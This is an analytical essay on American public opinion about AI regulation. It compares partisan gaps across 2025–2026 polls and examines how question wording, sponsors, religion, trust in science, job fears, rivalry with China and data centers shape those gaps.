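Republicans usually want less regulation than Democrats, yet a majority of Republicans support AI rules. One possible explanation is that many of them see AI as an exception. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) provides a way to check this, because the pollsters asked the same 2,257 likely voters whether they worried more that the government would regulate too much or not enough, first about AI and then about business in general.

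| More worried that the government | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will not regulate AI enough | 71% | 62% | 9 points |
| Will not regulate business enough | 65% | 25% | 40 points |

The share of Republicans who worried about too little regulation was 37 points higher when the subject was AI, compared with a 6-point difference among Democrats.

The AI question listed "will not regulate enough" first, while the business question listed "will regulate too much" first. Some people pick the first answer they see, so this ordering probably exaggerated the contrast. But it would have affected Democrats too, and their answers hardly changed. Order could explain most of the Republican change only if Republicans were about six times as susceptible to it.

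Republicans in November 2025 were therefore not applying their general view of regulation to AI, which is good evidence that ideology alone will not soon divide the parties over AI rules. The exception may not last, because opponents of a rule can always argue that it is ordinary red tape. In the same poll, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted national safety standards that developers must meet before releasing advanced AI systems.

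### Small changes in wording reverse the gap

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters included several versions of the testing question. A negative gap means that more Republicans than Democrats chose the answer.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support government safety testing, described as already under way | 56% | 65% | −9 points |
| Support a formal review that White House officials were considering | 64% | 66% | −2 points |
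| Prefer required government review to voluntary review | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Prefer a review like that for new drugs to light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Prefer safety rules to no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 points |
| Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 points |

With about 350 people in each party and a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample, a gap of less than about ten points could plausibly be due to chance, and most of these gaps are that small. But the 21-point difference between the first question and the fourth is too large to be chance, especially since the same people answered both.

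The first two questions were about things that Trump's government was doing or considering. Eight days before the poll began, Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a security review, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Republicans were at least as supportive as Democrats of testing by this government. When the question offered a choice between binding review and a lighter approach, Democrats were more supportive of binding review. The article reported only this fourth question, so a reader would have concluded that Democrats were more in favor of government review. An article about the first question would have suggested the opposite.

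Trump's name has a much larger effect on the party gap. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, found that 86% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans disapproved of his handling of AI policy, a gap of 68 points. When asked about their own priorities, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety over innovation.

The poll also suggests that many Republicans did not know Trump's position on AI. Although 77% of them approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were not sure. Asked what Trump prioritized, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety, and the rest did not know.

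In Annenberg's comparison of Trump with Kamala Harris, AI regulation had the smallest party gap of the eight policy areas, but the gap was still 65 points, since 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. The ranking shows only that AI is less partisan than immigration.

In the Demand Progress poll, the gap between the parties on state AI laws grew from 10 points to 23 after the questions began to mention the parties, mostly because Republican support fell. At first, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. The pollsters then described a fight in Congress in which Republicans wanted to block state laws and Democrats opposed the block. When they later asked whether states should be free to go beyond a national standard, 61% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans said yes.

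This was not an experiment, and the second question, unlike the first, offered a national standard, which some Republicans may have preferred. About a third of the sample had also stopped answering by then. Still, the change matches the effect of party signals on opinion about stem cells and vaccines.

### Who pays for the poll and who answers it

Several of these pollsters have an interest in the results. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI safety rules. Demand Progress is a progressive group that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, and Navigator Research advises progressives on messaging. Rasmussen's results tend to favor Republicans.

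Overall support for regulation varies little by poll sponsor. Rasmussen found 64% in favor and Navigator 66%, while 65% told Annenberg, a university center, in the spring that the government had done too little. Only 26% of voters chose Rasmussen's alternative answer, that the government should stay out of the way and let the free market decide, even though that wording should appeal to conservatives.

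Sponsors have more influence over poll results when they choose the alternative answer. Only 8% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred no regulation to safety rules, and only 7% in the Demand Progress poll wanted developers to decide whether their own models were safe. When the AI Policy Institute offered voluntary review as the alternative, 22% chose it. Support of 80% or more usually means that few people would defend the other answer.

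Offering a middle option also changes the results. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In Pew's latest survey, 37% of people chose the middle answer, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 52% were more concerned. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 19% chose "totally neutral", 18% were excited, and 56% were concerned.

How pollsters recruit respondents may affect the party gap they measure. Pew and Annenberg recruit their panels at random, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. The AI Policy Institute, Demand Progress and *Trump and AI* used web panels, whose members usually volunteer. Some of them answer carelessly, which makes any two groups look more alike. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues expected this in their own web survey, but dropping the least attentive quarter of respondents barely changed the results.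 Careless answers may therefore have narrowed the gaps in the web polls a little, but they are unlikely to have hidden a divide as wide as the one on business regulation.

Nearly all these polls report results by party, not ideology. The two are usually correlated, and in a December 2025 Fox News poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans, and liberals more likely than conservatives, to favor slower AI development. But none of the published party figures controls for age, education or religion. The 2021 survey is still the best evidence on ideology.

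### Neither party owns the issue

Polls in 2026 differed on which party voters thought would handle AI better. In April, Fox News found 51% choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. A New York Times/Siena poll published in mid-September had Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, and AI was the only issue on which they led (Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%.

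The two September polls agree on the Democrats but differ by 13 points on the Republicans. In Quinnipiac's poll, 13% volunteered that there was no difference between the parties and 16% gave no opinion, so some people who would choose the Republicans if pressed may not hold that view strongly. In the same poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI.

The midterms did not make AI a test of party loyalty either. In post-election polling by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. These results cover voters as a whole. There will be no good measure of whether the election widened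 the gap between the parties until pollsters repeat a question like Annenberg's or Pew's and publish the results by party.

### Ideology or the presidency?

The shift in confidence follows the presidency. Republicans were more doubtful in 2024, under Biden, and Democrats were more doubtful by 2026, under Trump. A change in ideology is a poor explanation because people rarely change their basic outlook that fast, and ideology would not lead conservatives who distrust government regulators to gain confidence in them.

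The timing supports this reading. In Pew's survey of March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Republicans already trusted the United States to regulate AI more than Democrats did. Democrats' lower trust did not extend to regulators generally, since 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 33% of Republicans.

Confidence in the government's handling of AI shifted when Trump replaced Biden, as did opinion on whether the country is losing ground in science, while trust in scientists barely changed.

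Part of the 20-point change in confidence among Democrats probably reflects their judgment of policy rather than party loyalty. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order and tried to limit state laws, which gave anyone who wanted strict rules a reason to lose confidence. This does not explain why Republicans gained confidence, since most of them wanted more regulation and the government was doing less.

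President Trump has embraced OpenAI and fought with Anthropic, which could explain why OpenAI's reputation now divides the parties while Anthropic's does not. But the opinion data on Anthropic covers only one year, and the companies differ in many other ways.

Conservatives were less supportive of government regulation of AI in 2021, when Biden was president, and Republicans were less supportive in 2026, under Trump. Because the gap had the same direction under presidents of both parties, it more likely comes from ideology than from which party holds the presidency. The two surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show whether the gap has grown.

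If confidence in the government to regulate AI follows the presidency and a Democrat takes office in January 2029, Pew should find by the end of that year that more Republicans than Democrats lack that confidence. If Democrats are still the more doubtful party, confidence does not follow the presidency. Whoever wins, the party gap on whether government should do more should not reverse.

### The closest match is modified food

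Opinion by party on AI safety rules looks most like opinion by party on genetically modified food. Distrust of the industry is common in both parties, majorities in both want rules, and neither party has a settled advantage on the issue. But the parties are further apart on AI rules, where most gaps are between 5 and 13 points, than they were on the health effects of modified food, where the gap was about one point.

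The stem cell pattern fits less well, because no presidential candidate has campaigned against a rival's decision on AI. Figures broken down by party cannot show whether there is a religious divide.

The predictions for individual policies have a mixed record so far. One prediction was that conservatives would be less supportive of limits on frontier AI, and Republicans were 17 points less likely than Democrats to prefer a temporary ban to no regulation. But when the AI Policy Institute asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed. The party gap seems to depend on whether the question mentions a legal ban.

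One prediction was that conservatives would support testing less than liberals if a federal agency ran it. Under Trump, Republicans were slightly more supportive of government testing than Democrats, so the prediction should have specified which party controls the agency. The main prediction was that the gap would be under five points if independent experts ran the testing, but no poll has directly tested this by party. On the closest question, about national safety standards, the gap was exactly five points.

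Opinion on AI rules could still split by party as opinion on school vaccine requirements did. Many of the party gaps on AI rules in 2026 are about as small as the gap on vaccine requirements was in 2019, before it quadrupled.

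## Religion, trust in science and opinion on AI

Polls that report AI opinion only by party would not show a divide between religious and secular Americans. On stem cells, that divide was visible two years before the party gap widened. Two surveys from May 2024 measured both religiosity and politics, and they suggest that religion and conservatism can push people in opposite directions on AI, although they pushed people the same way on embryo research.

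### Religious people and conservatives on different sides

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about AI systems that might have subjective experience, meaning that they could perceive the world and feel pleasure or pain from their own point of view. Members of the public, recruited online, each rated seven statements, drawn at random from fourteen, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). At the end of the survey, they rated their religiosity from 1 to 7 and their politics from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

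Among the public, 66% agreed that governments should regulate such systems now, while 31% agreed with a ban and 41% disagreed. In regressions that included religiosity, politics, age, gender and use of generative AI, more religious people were more supportive of regulating now and of a ban. People further to the right were less supportive of regulating now and more supportive of having no regulation.

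About 360 members of the public rated each statement. In a sample of that size, a result is significant at the 5% level only if the correlation, after adjusting for the other factors, is about 0.1 or more. Assuming a typical spread of religiosity, the most religious people would have scored at least 0.4 points higher than the least religious on the five-point scale. That difference is modest, and the true one could be smaller, because estimates that barely reach significance tend to be too large.

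The result on religion also needs to be replicated. The team tested five traits against fourteen statements without correcting for multiple comparisons, and chance alone would produce three or four significant results in 70 tests. Among the AI researchers, those who were more religious were more likely to want governments to encourage the development of such systems, the opposite of the public's pattern.

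If the result holds, religious conservatives have a religious reason to want a ban on AI that might have feelings and a political reason to oppose new regulation. Their religion and politics did not conflict in this way over stem cells, since conservatism and religious fundamentalism both lowered support for funding the research in Drummond and Fischhoff's data.

This could help explain why the party gaps on AI rules are small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step up in religiosity raises support for a rule by 0.08 points and each step to the right lowers it by 0.06. If Republicans are on average one step more religious than Democrats and four steps further right, their support is lower by:

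(4 × 0.06) − (1 × 0.08) = 0.16 points

If the two parties were equally religious, the gap between them would be 0.24 points. Religion would therefore offset a third of the effect of ideology, and the gap would widen if religious Republicans stopped worrying about AI.

### Concern without opposition

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults about AI in general. People rated their concern about eight possible outcomes, including faked images in elections, robots that care for the elderly and robots that become conscious. They also rated how much they supported developing AI further and whether its benefits outweighed its risks. All ratings used seven-point scales.

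The table shows how much each answer changed with each step up in religiosity or trust in science, and how Republicans and Democrats differed from everyone else. Standard errors are in parentheses, and a dagger marks results that were not significant.

| | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI | Benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity (1–7) | 0.08 (0.02) | −0.01 (0.02) † | 0.01 (0.02) † |
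| Trust in science (1–7) | −0.17 (0.03) | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.22 (0.03) |
| Republican | 0.03 (0.09) † | 0.08 (0.10) † | 0.12 (0.10) † |
| Democrat | −0.01 (0.09) † | 0.05 (0.10) † | 0.09 (0.10) † |

The most religious people were about half a point more concerned about AI than the least religious (6 × 0.08 = 0.48), but about as supportive of developing it. Even at the edge of the margin of error, their support would be only about 0.3 points lower.

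The two surveys took place in the same month, so events cannot explain why religious people favored bans in one and accepted development in the other. The subject probably matters more, since an AI that feels pain raises religious questions that a translation program does not. Palm and colleagues also controlled for whether people thought scientists should understand AI's problems before releasing more of it. If religion makes people more cautious in this way, religion's coefficient omits that part of its effect.

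Earlier studies that Palm and colleagues review do not consistently link religion to aversion to AI either. Strongly religious Polish students feared AI more than other students did, but in another study, people who had been thinking about God were more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations.

### Worry among churchgoers

Surveys that compare denominations mostly ask about AI's effect on faith. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2025 survey of 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers. In it, 61% agreed that AI's influence on Christianity concerned them and 28% disagreed, according to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026). Agreement was 67% among people with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the rest. It was 64% among Presbyterians, 62% among Baptists and 48%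 among Methodists.

How often people attended made little difference. Among those who went to church at least four times a month, 26% were unconcerned, compared with 31% of those who went one to three times. The survey included only churchgoers, so it cannot show how they differ from people who never attend.

In a companion survey of Protestant pastors, Lifeway Research (2026) found that 24% of Lutherans and 20% of Baptists were deliberately avoiding AI in their ministry, compared with 8% of Holiness pastors. Holiness churches are also theologically conservative, so conservative theology does not by itself lead pastors to avoid AI.

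Few surveys compare religious people with the whole public. Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports an American Bible Society survey of 2,506 adults in which practicing Christians were more skeptical of AI than Americans in general. Christianity Daily reports a November 2025 survey of 1,514 adults by the Christian research firm Barna, in which 34% of practicing Christians considered spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's, compared with 30% of all adults. That difference is too small to mean much, but it doesn't suggest that Christians avoid AI. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* describes Barna data in which pastors and practicing Christians had this worry but still used AI.

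The wording of the question may matter here too. In a Pew survey of about 5,000 Americans, 73% wanted AI to stay out of advice on religious faith altogether, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025). Someone could think a chatbot's advice is often as good as a pastor's and still not want it to replace the pastor.

None of these surveys asked churchgoers whether AI companies should have to test their models. A Baptist who fears that chatbots will mislead believers could want strict regulation, or could think churches should deal with the problem.

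### What religious bodies have said

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took up AI early. In 2019 its public policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), released an evangelical statement of principles on AI that more than 70 leaders signed. In 2023, delegates to the convention's annual meeting adopted what was probably the first resolution on AI by a major denomination. They called for "the utmost care and discernment" and declared that "God alone has the power to create life", but also saw "unprecedented opportunities for advancement" (all quoted in Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*).

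In June 2026 a group of Southern Baptist leaders published the Brentwood Statement, a guide to using AI in ministry. According to The Baptist Paper, its main drafter, Jason Thacker, said it was meant to help churches avoid embracing or rejecting the tools uncritically.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, to AI. He released the 83-page *Magnifica Humanitas* on May 25, 2026, and warned that AI could widen inequality, weaken democracy and undermine what it means to be human, according to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026). The U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops' *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) quotes Leo's view that human beings transcend "their data profiles and any possible technical simulation". Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended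 the presentation at the Vatican.

Pope Leo and the Southern Baptists both urge caution about AI, but neither position clearly belongs to one American party. Leo's attack on the power of large technology companies resembles what many Democrats say, while white evangelicals are mostly Republican. During the stem cell dispute, by contrast, the Catholic bishops and conservative evangelicals both opposed the research, and the Democratic nominee campaigned for it.

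Churches may not change many minds about AI. Most white Catholics favored stem cell research in 2004 despite the Vatican's opposition. Most churchgoers do not see their clergy as belonging mostly to one party, which makes it harder for a sermon to signal a party's position. In Pew Research Center's *What Political Issues Do Americans Hear About in Church?* (2026), 19% of people who attended at least monthly thought their clergy were mostly Republicans, 8% thought they were mostly Democrats, 27% considered them mixed, and 44% were unsure.

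### Personhood, companions and abortion

Legal personhood for AI touches religious doctrine more directly than the other AI questions Americans are likely to argue about. Christians traditionally teach that human beings have a dignity unique in creation because God made them in his image. A law that treated a machine as a person would conflict with this teaching, and so might a claim to have built a machine with a soul. AI companions raise a related question, because Leo says people find the fullness of life in relationships. Requiring companies to test frontier models or disclose the results touches no obvious doctrine. If the AI dispute develops as the stem cell dispute did, it is therefore more likely to begin with conscious machines or companions than with safety testing.

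Southern Baptists already use the language of personhood in disputes over the beginning and end of life. *Proposed Resolutions* (2026), written for the convention's June meeting, includes a resolution against assisted suicide that declares human life sacred "from conception until natural death" because God created people in his image. The resolution blames the spread of assisted suicide partly on worldviews that reject "a biblical view of personhood". Pew Research Center found that Catholics and white evangelicals are the churchgoers most likely to have heard their clergy speak recently about abortion. An argument about AI personhood would therefore reach people who are already familiar with the term.

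There is little sign so far that anyone has tied an AI safety rule to abortion, and the link would be hard to make. Opponents of abortion could extend their objection to embryonic stem cell research because it destroys embryos, but training an AI model does not. Supporters of legal abortion also have no particular reason to want rights for machines, so AI safety would not simply divide people along the same lines. The exception is AI that helps scientists edit embryos, since the same objection would apply to it.

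### What trust in science predicts

In Palm and colleagues' survey, trust in science had a larger effect on opinions about AI than religiosity did. From the lowest to the highest level of trust, concern about AI fell by about 1 point (6 × 0.17) and support for developing it rose by about 1.3 (6 × 0.22). This is what we would expect from biotechnology, since people who trusted science more were also more willing to eat genetically modified food.

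However, the question was whether science lets us overcome almost any problem or creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones. Someone who thinks science usually creates new problems will naturally expect AI to do so too. The result is therefore better evidence about people's optimism than about whether they believe scientists.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) uses Annenberg surveys of national probability samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults. Respondents rated scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 items, such as competence and honesty about mistakes. In February 2025, AI scientists scored almost as well as scientists in general on competence (3.65 against 3.91), but much worse on trustworthiness (2.97 against 3.56). Their lowest score, 2.33, was on unintended consequences.

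Liberals rated scientists more highly than conservatives did, but the gap was smallest for AI scientists:

| Average rating of | Liberal–conservative gap | Variation that ideology explains |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists, 2024 | 0.48 points | 7% |
| AI scientists, 2025 | 0.28 points | 2% |
| Scientists in general, 2025 | 0.85 points | 17% |
| Climate scientists, 2023 | 1.32 points | 31% |

Ideology predicted support for federal funding of science in general, but not support for funding AI research. The wide gap between liberals and conservatives in trust in science has therefore mostly not spread to AI.

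This is evidence against the vaccine pattern, in which one party comes to distrust the relevant experts before the parties fight over a rule. The gap between the parties in trust in AI scientists narrowed between 2024 and 2025. But the latest survey took place well before Trump called AI's dangers a hoax in September 2026, and a new one could give a different result.

Walter and colleagues also found no sign that Christian media turn people against AI scientists. After adjusting for ideology and other media, people with more exposure to Christian media rated AI scientists slightly higher in 2024 and no differently in 2025.

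### Why trust could work either way

Some AI scientists promote the technology and others warn about it, so the effect of trusting them depends on which message people have heard. Suppose that 50% of the people who trust AI scientists have mainly heard about AI's benefits and 30% have mainly heard warnings. If each message changes the minds of one in five people who hear it, trust in AI scientists changes support for limits on AI by:

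0.20 × (30 − 50) = −4 points

If the shares were reversed, support would rise by 4 points. With equal shares, the two effects would cancel, and a regression would show no link between trust and support even though scientists had changed many people's minds. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a survey must ask what people think AI scientists recommend.

Distrust of AI scientists is just as ambiguous. Someone who considers them careless has a good reason to want outside tests, while someone who thinks they exaggerate the danger to advertise their products may see no need for testing. Both would give AI scientists low ratings for trustworthiness.

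Evidence on trust in other institutions is also limited. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulating AI and trust in either technology firms or government, after adjusting for how risky people considered AI. The result comes from pooled data on seven countries, so it could miss a link in the United States alone, and it concerns only whether AI requires regulation. Trust may matter more for opinions on who should regulate it. Another American study, which Palm and colleagues cite, found that people who trusted technology corporations more preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

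Trust in companies should therefore predict the choice between outside testing and self-testing better than it predicts concern about AI. Universities could be among the independent experts who run the outside tests, but these studies do not show how trust in universities relates to opinion on AI.

### Which predictions hold

The table of forecasts included twelve predictions about religiosity and trust in science, and the AI evidence bears on only three of them.

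The prediction that religious people would be more supportive of limits on frontier AI partly holds. They were more supportive of banning AI with subjective experience, but they were not less supportive of developing AI in general. Of the three results, this is the most worth retesting, because conservatives were expected to lean the opposite way from religious people, and Dreksler and colleagues found that they did.

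The prediction that trust in science would make no difference to support for limits on AI looks wrong. People with more trust in science were more supportive of developing AI, so they are probably less supportive of restricting it. This is an inference, because the survey asked about development rather than limits, and it rests on the question about unintended consequences.

The evidence on AI personhood is weak and points away from the forecast, which was that religious people would be more opposed to it and that conservatism would make no difference. Dreksler and colleagues highlight no link between religiosity and the public's views on rights for AI with subjective experience, but they report that people further to the right were less supportive of giving such AI legal protection from harm. The forecast could still be right, because legal protection is less than personhood. Animal cruelty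 laws, for example, protect animals without making them legal persons.

No AI survey described here tests the other nine predictions, which cover independent testing, liability, children's AI companions and altering human genes or brains. Pew has broken down opinion on climate change by both religious commitment and party. A similar breakdown of one question about testing AI models before release would show whether there is a religious divide on the rule that matters most for AI safety.

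## Jobs, rivalry with China and data centers: influences that biotechnology lacked

AI threatens office jobs, is part of a rivalry with China, and needs data centers that use a lot of electricity. Past biotechnology disputes are a poor guide to how Americans react to these issues. Pollsters have begun to measure how each affects opinion, and the results don't always follow the usual party lines.

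### Who expects to lose from AI

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 adults in November 2023, half in the United States and half in Canada. People watched a short video about ChatGPT and read about a company that had adopted generative AI. They then said what they expected to happen to the company's profits, to the demand for its products and their quality and price, and to its workers' wages, jobs and skills and the inequality among them.

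Latent class analysis sorts people into a few groups by their whole pattern of answers. It estimates each group's size, how its members tend to answer, and how likely each person is to belong to it. Borwein and colleagues chose four groups because adding more improved the model's fit only a little.

| Group | Share | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, but AI replaces workers' skills, wages and hiring fall, and products get worse and cost more |
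| Complementers | 33.5% | AI makes workers better at their jobs and improves products, though prices rise and hiring falls |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference to anything |

Respondents then picked up to three of ten government policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular choices across the groups. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to want to tax AI, regulate it and cut immigration. Complementers were more likely to want education, retraining and, oddly, trade restrictions. Skeptics were the least interested in most policies, apart from cutting immigration.

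The list presented regulation as a way to deal with the downsides of new technology, mainly lost jobs. Choosing regulation is therefore weak evidence that someone wants companies to test models for dangerous abilities.

In the United States, Substituters and Skeptics were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020, and less likely to have voted for Biden. These differences are statistically significant but may be small, since with roughly 850 Americans in each of the two biggest groups, a gap of five or six points in vote share would be enough to reach significance. Substituters were also more often white and rural, and Complementers more often Black, urban and university-educated, traits that predict how people vote regardless of their views on AI.

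Even a strong link between job fears and party would have little effect on polls about AI rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats are Substituters, and that Substituters are 10 points more likely than other people to want AI regulated. Job fears would then raise Republican support, relative to Democratic support, by:

(0.45 − 0.30) × 10 = 1.5 points

That is far too little to notice in a typical poll. Job fears would matter more if politicians campaigned on them, and the Canadian results suggest that politicians on either side could. Canadian Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for the left-wing New Democratic Party, which has close ties to unions, whereas in the other country the same fear is more common on the right.

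### Republican voters and a president who backs the industry

The survey took place when Republicans were still the more worried party, but that difference had disappeared by 2025. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that by December 2025, Republicans who viewed AI favorably outnumbered those who viewed it unfavorably by 17 points, compared with 2 points among Democrats. The Republican lean among Substituters may well have also weakened since 2023.

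Borwein and colleagues note that the Trump administration has since allied itself with the big AI companies, while many of its voters expect AI to replace workers. They suggest that Republican politicians may redirect this anxiety toward immigration, as populist parties did with earlier waves of automation. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans have tied themselves to AI companies too publicly to back away convincingly, which lets Democrats accuse them of selling out workers.

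*Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (POLITICO, May 2026) reported that only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow.

A project now under way will directly test whether Republicans change their minds to match their leaders. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes the project, in which Beatrice Magistro, one of the 2023 survey's designers, will interview 2,000 Americans in each of four waves over 18 months. If party signals are the stronger influence, the share of Substituters should fall among Republicans relative to Democrats. If it doesn't, many Republicans will still fear an industry that their leaders promote.

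Retraining divides the parties less. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reports that people of every party in the United States and Canada ranked retraining first and regulatory oversight second. It also quotes Magistro as saying that attitudes to AI are "still very malleable".

### Staying ahead of China

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. This argument appeals to national loyalty, which Republicans and Democrats do not feel equally strongly, so it can divide the parties on a question where they otherwise barely differ.

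The gaps between the parties are small when survey questions don't mention China. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. The table adds questions about regulation and about America's place in the world.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026) | 85% | 84% | 1 point |
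| There should be more regulation of AI (Russell and colleagues, December 2025) | 63% | 59% | 4 points |
| Put the public interest first (Fox News, May 2026) | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Prioritize safety over innovation (*Trump and AI*, September 2026) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Coordinate with other countries on AI (Fox News, May 2026) | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 points |
| It is extremely or very important that the US leads in AI (Pew, June 2026) | 34% | 54% | 20 points |

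The two Fox News rows are the most useful comparison because the same voters answered both questions. The gap more than tripled when the subject changed from the public interest to working with other countries. But the two questions differ by more than a mention of China. None of these polls isolated the effect of mentioning China, which would require asking half the sample about a testing rule and the other half about the same rule "even if China gets ahead".

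The last row comes from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults. Age divided people more than party did, since 56% of those aged 65 and over thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Some of the party gap may therefore exist because Republicans are older on average. Signals from party leaders are a less obvious explanation, because although Trump has talked of "global dominance" in AI, Biden also stressed keeping the technology away from adversaries such as China.

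Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12% thought the United States was. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43% against 30%) but cared less about the United States leading. A belief that the country is behind therefore doesn't explain why Republicans care more about leading.

When people must choose between safety and speed in a poll, the result depends on how clearly the question states the downside of choosing safety. In December, Balara (2025) reported in *Fox News Poll* that eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Respondents could choose caution without explicitly accepting that China would win.

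Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even when told that the United States might lose its lead. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, but they were clearly less supportive than Democrats. In a similar survey in March 2025, Swartz found majorities for stricter rules across party lines. Swartz describes Republican support in weaker terms in 2026, which may mean that it had fallen, although the two surveys' questions were not identical.

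The most recent result is also the least favorable for safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a September 2026 POLITICO poll in which 63% of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

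People who choose safety can still be concerned about China. In Swartz's 2025 survey, a majority also wanted to slow China's AI development. Many voters want both a lead over China and safety rules, and an opponent of a safety bill can make them choose between the two.

### Data centers next door

Public opinion of data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models, has turned negative very quickly. POLITICO's *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who would oppose one within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January 2026 to 50% in October. In late November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reported higher opposition among voters, though the two polls differed in their questions and in the groups they surveyed.

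In December 2025, before most of the shift, 36% of Americans favored a local data center, 32% opposed one and 32% were unsure. Among Republicans, supporters outnumbered opponents by 15 points, while among Democrats, opponents outnumbered supporters by 5. This 20-point difference in net support corresponds to a gap of about 10 points in the share of each party in favor, because net support also reflects the difference in opposition. Russell and colleagues found that the main worry in both parties was that data centers would use too much energy and raise local utility bills.

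Opposition to data centers has since grown in both parties, but not equally. *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) reported in July that opposition had risen across the political spectrum since January. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026), published the same month, described attitudes as both more negative and more divided by party. These accounts are compatible, as opinion on same-sex marriage also moved in one direction in both parties, but further among Democrats.

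Opposition to data centers is probably less partisan when it is about electricity bills, which everyone pays, than when it is about the environment, over which Americans already divide sharply by party. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, reported a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Although the headline describes the parties as unified, Democrats accounted for much of the increase. The article also describes a Virginia Republican who thinks data centers help the country compete with other nations but worries about how much electricity they use, so one person's concerns about international rivalry and data centers can conflict.

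Politicians in both parties have responded by backing limits on data centers. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, approved a one-year moratorium on new projects, and Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a pause. GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* reports that the Republican and Democratic candidates for governor of Ohio both promised to restrict data centers.

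The campaign still linked the issue to party. Of 579 advertisements that mentioned data centers in close House, Senate and governor's races, virtually all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them. According to POLITICO, nearly half of Americans now think Republicans are the party more in favor of building data centers, up from 38% in January. In the same poll, 47% said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, and 36% said this of a Republican. Some of that difference must reflect how many people would consider voting for a Republican at all in 2026. The parties differed little when a candidate supported a data center, with 41% less likely to back such a Republican and 39% less likely to back such a Democrat.

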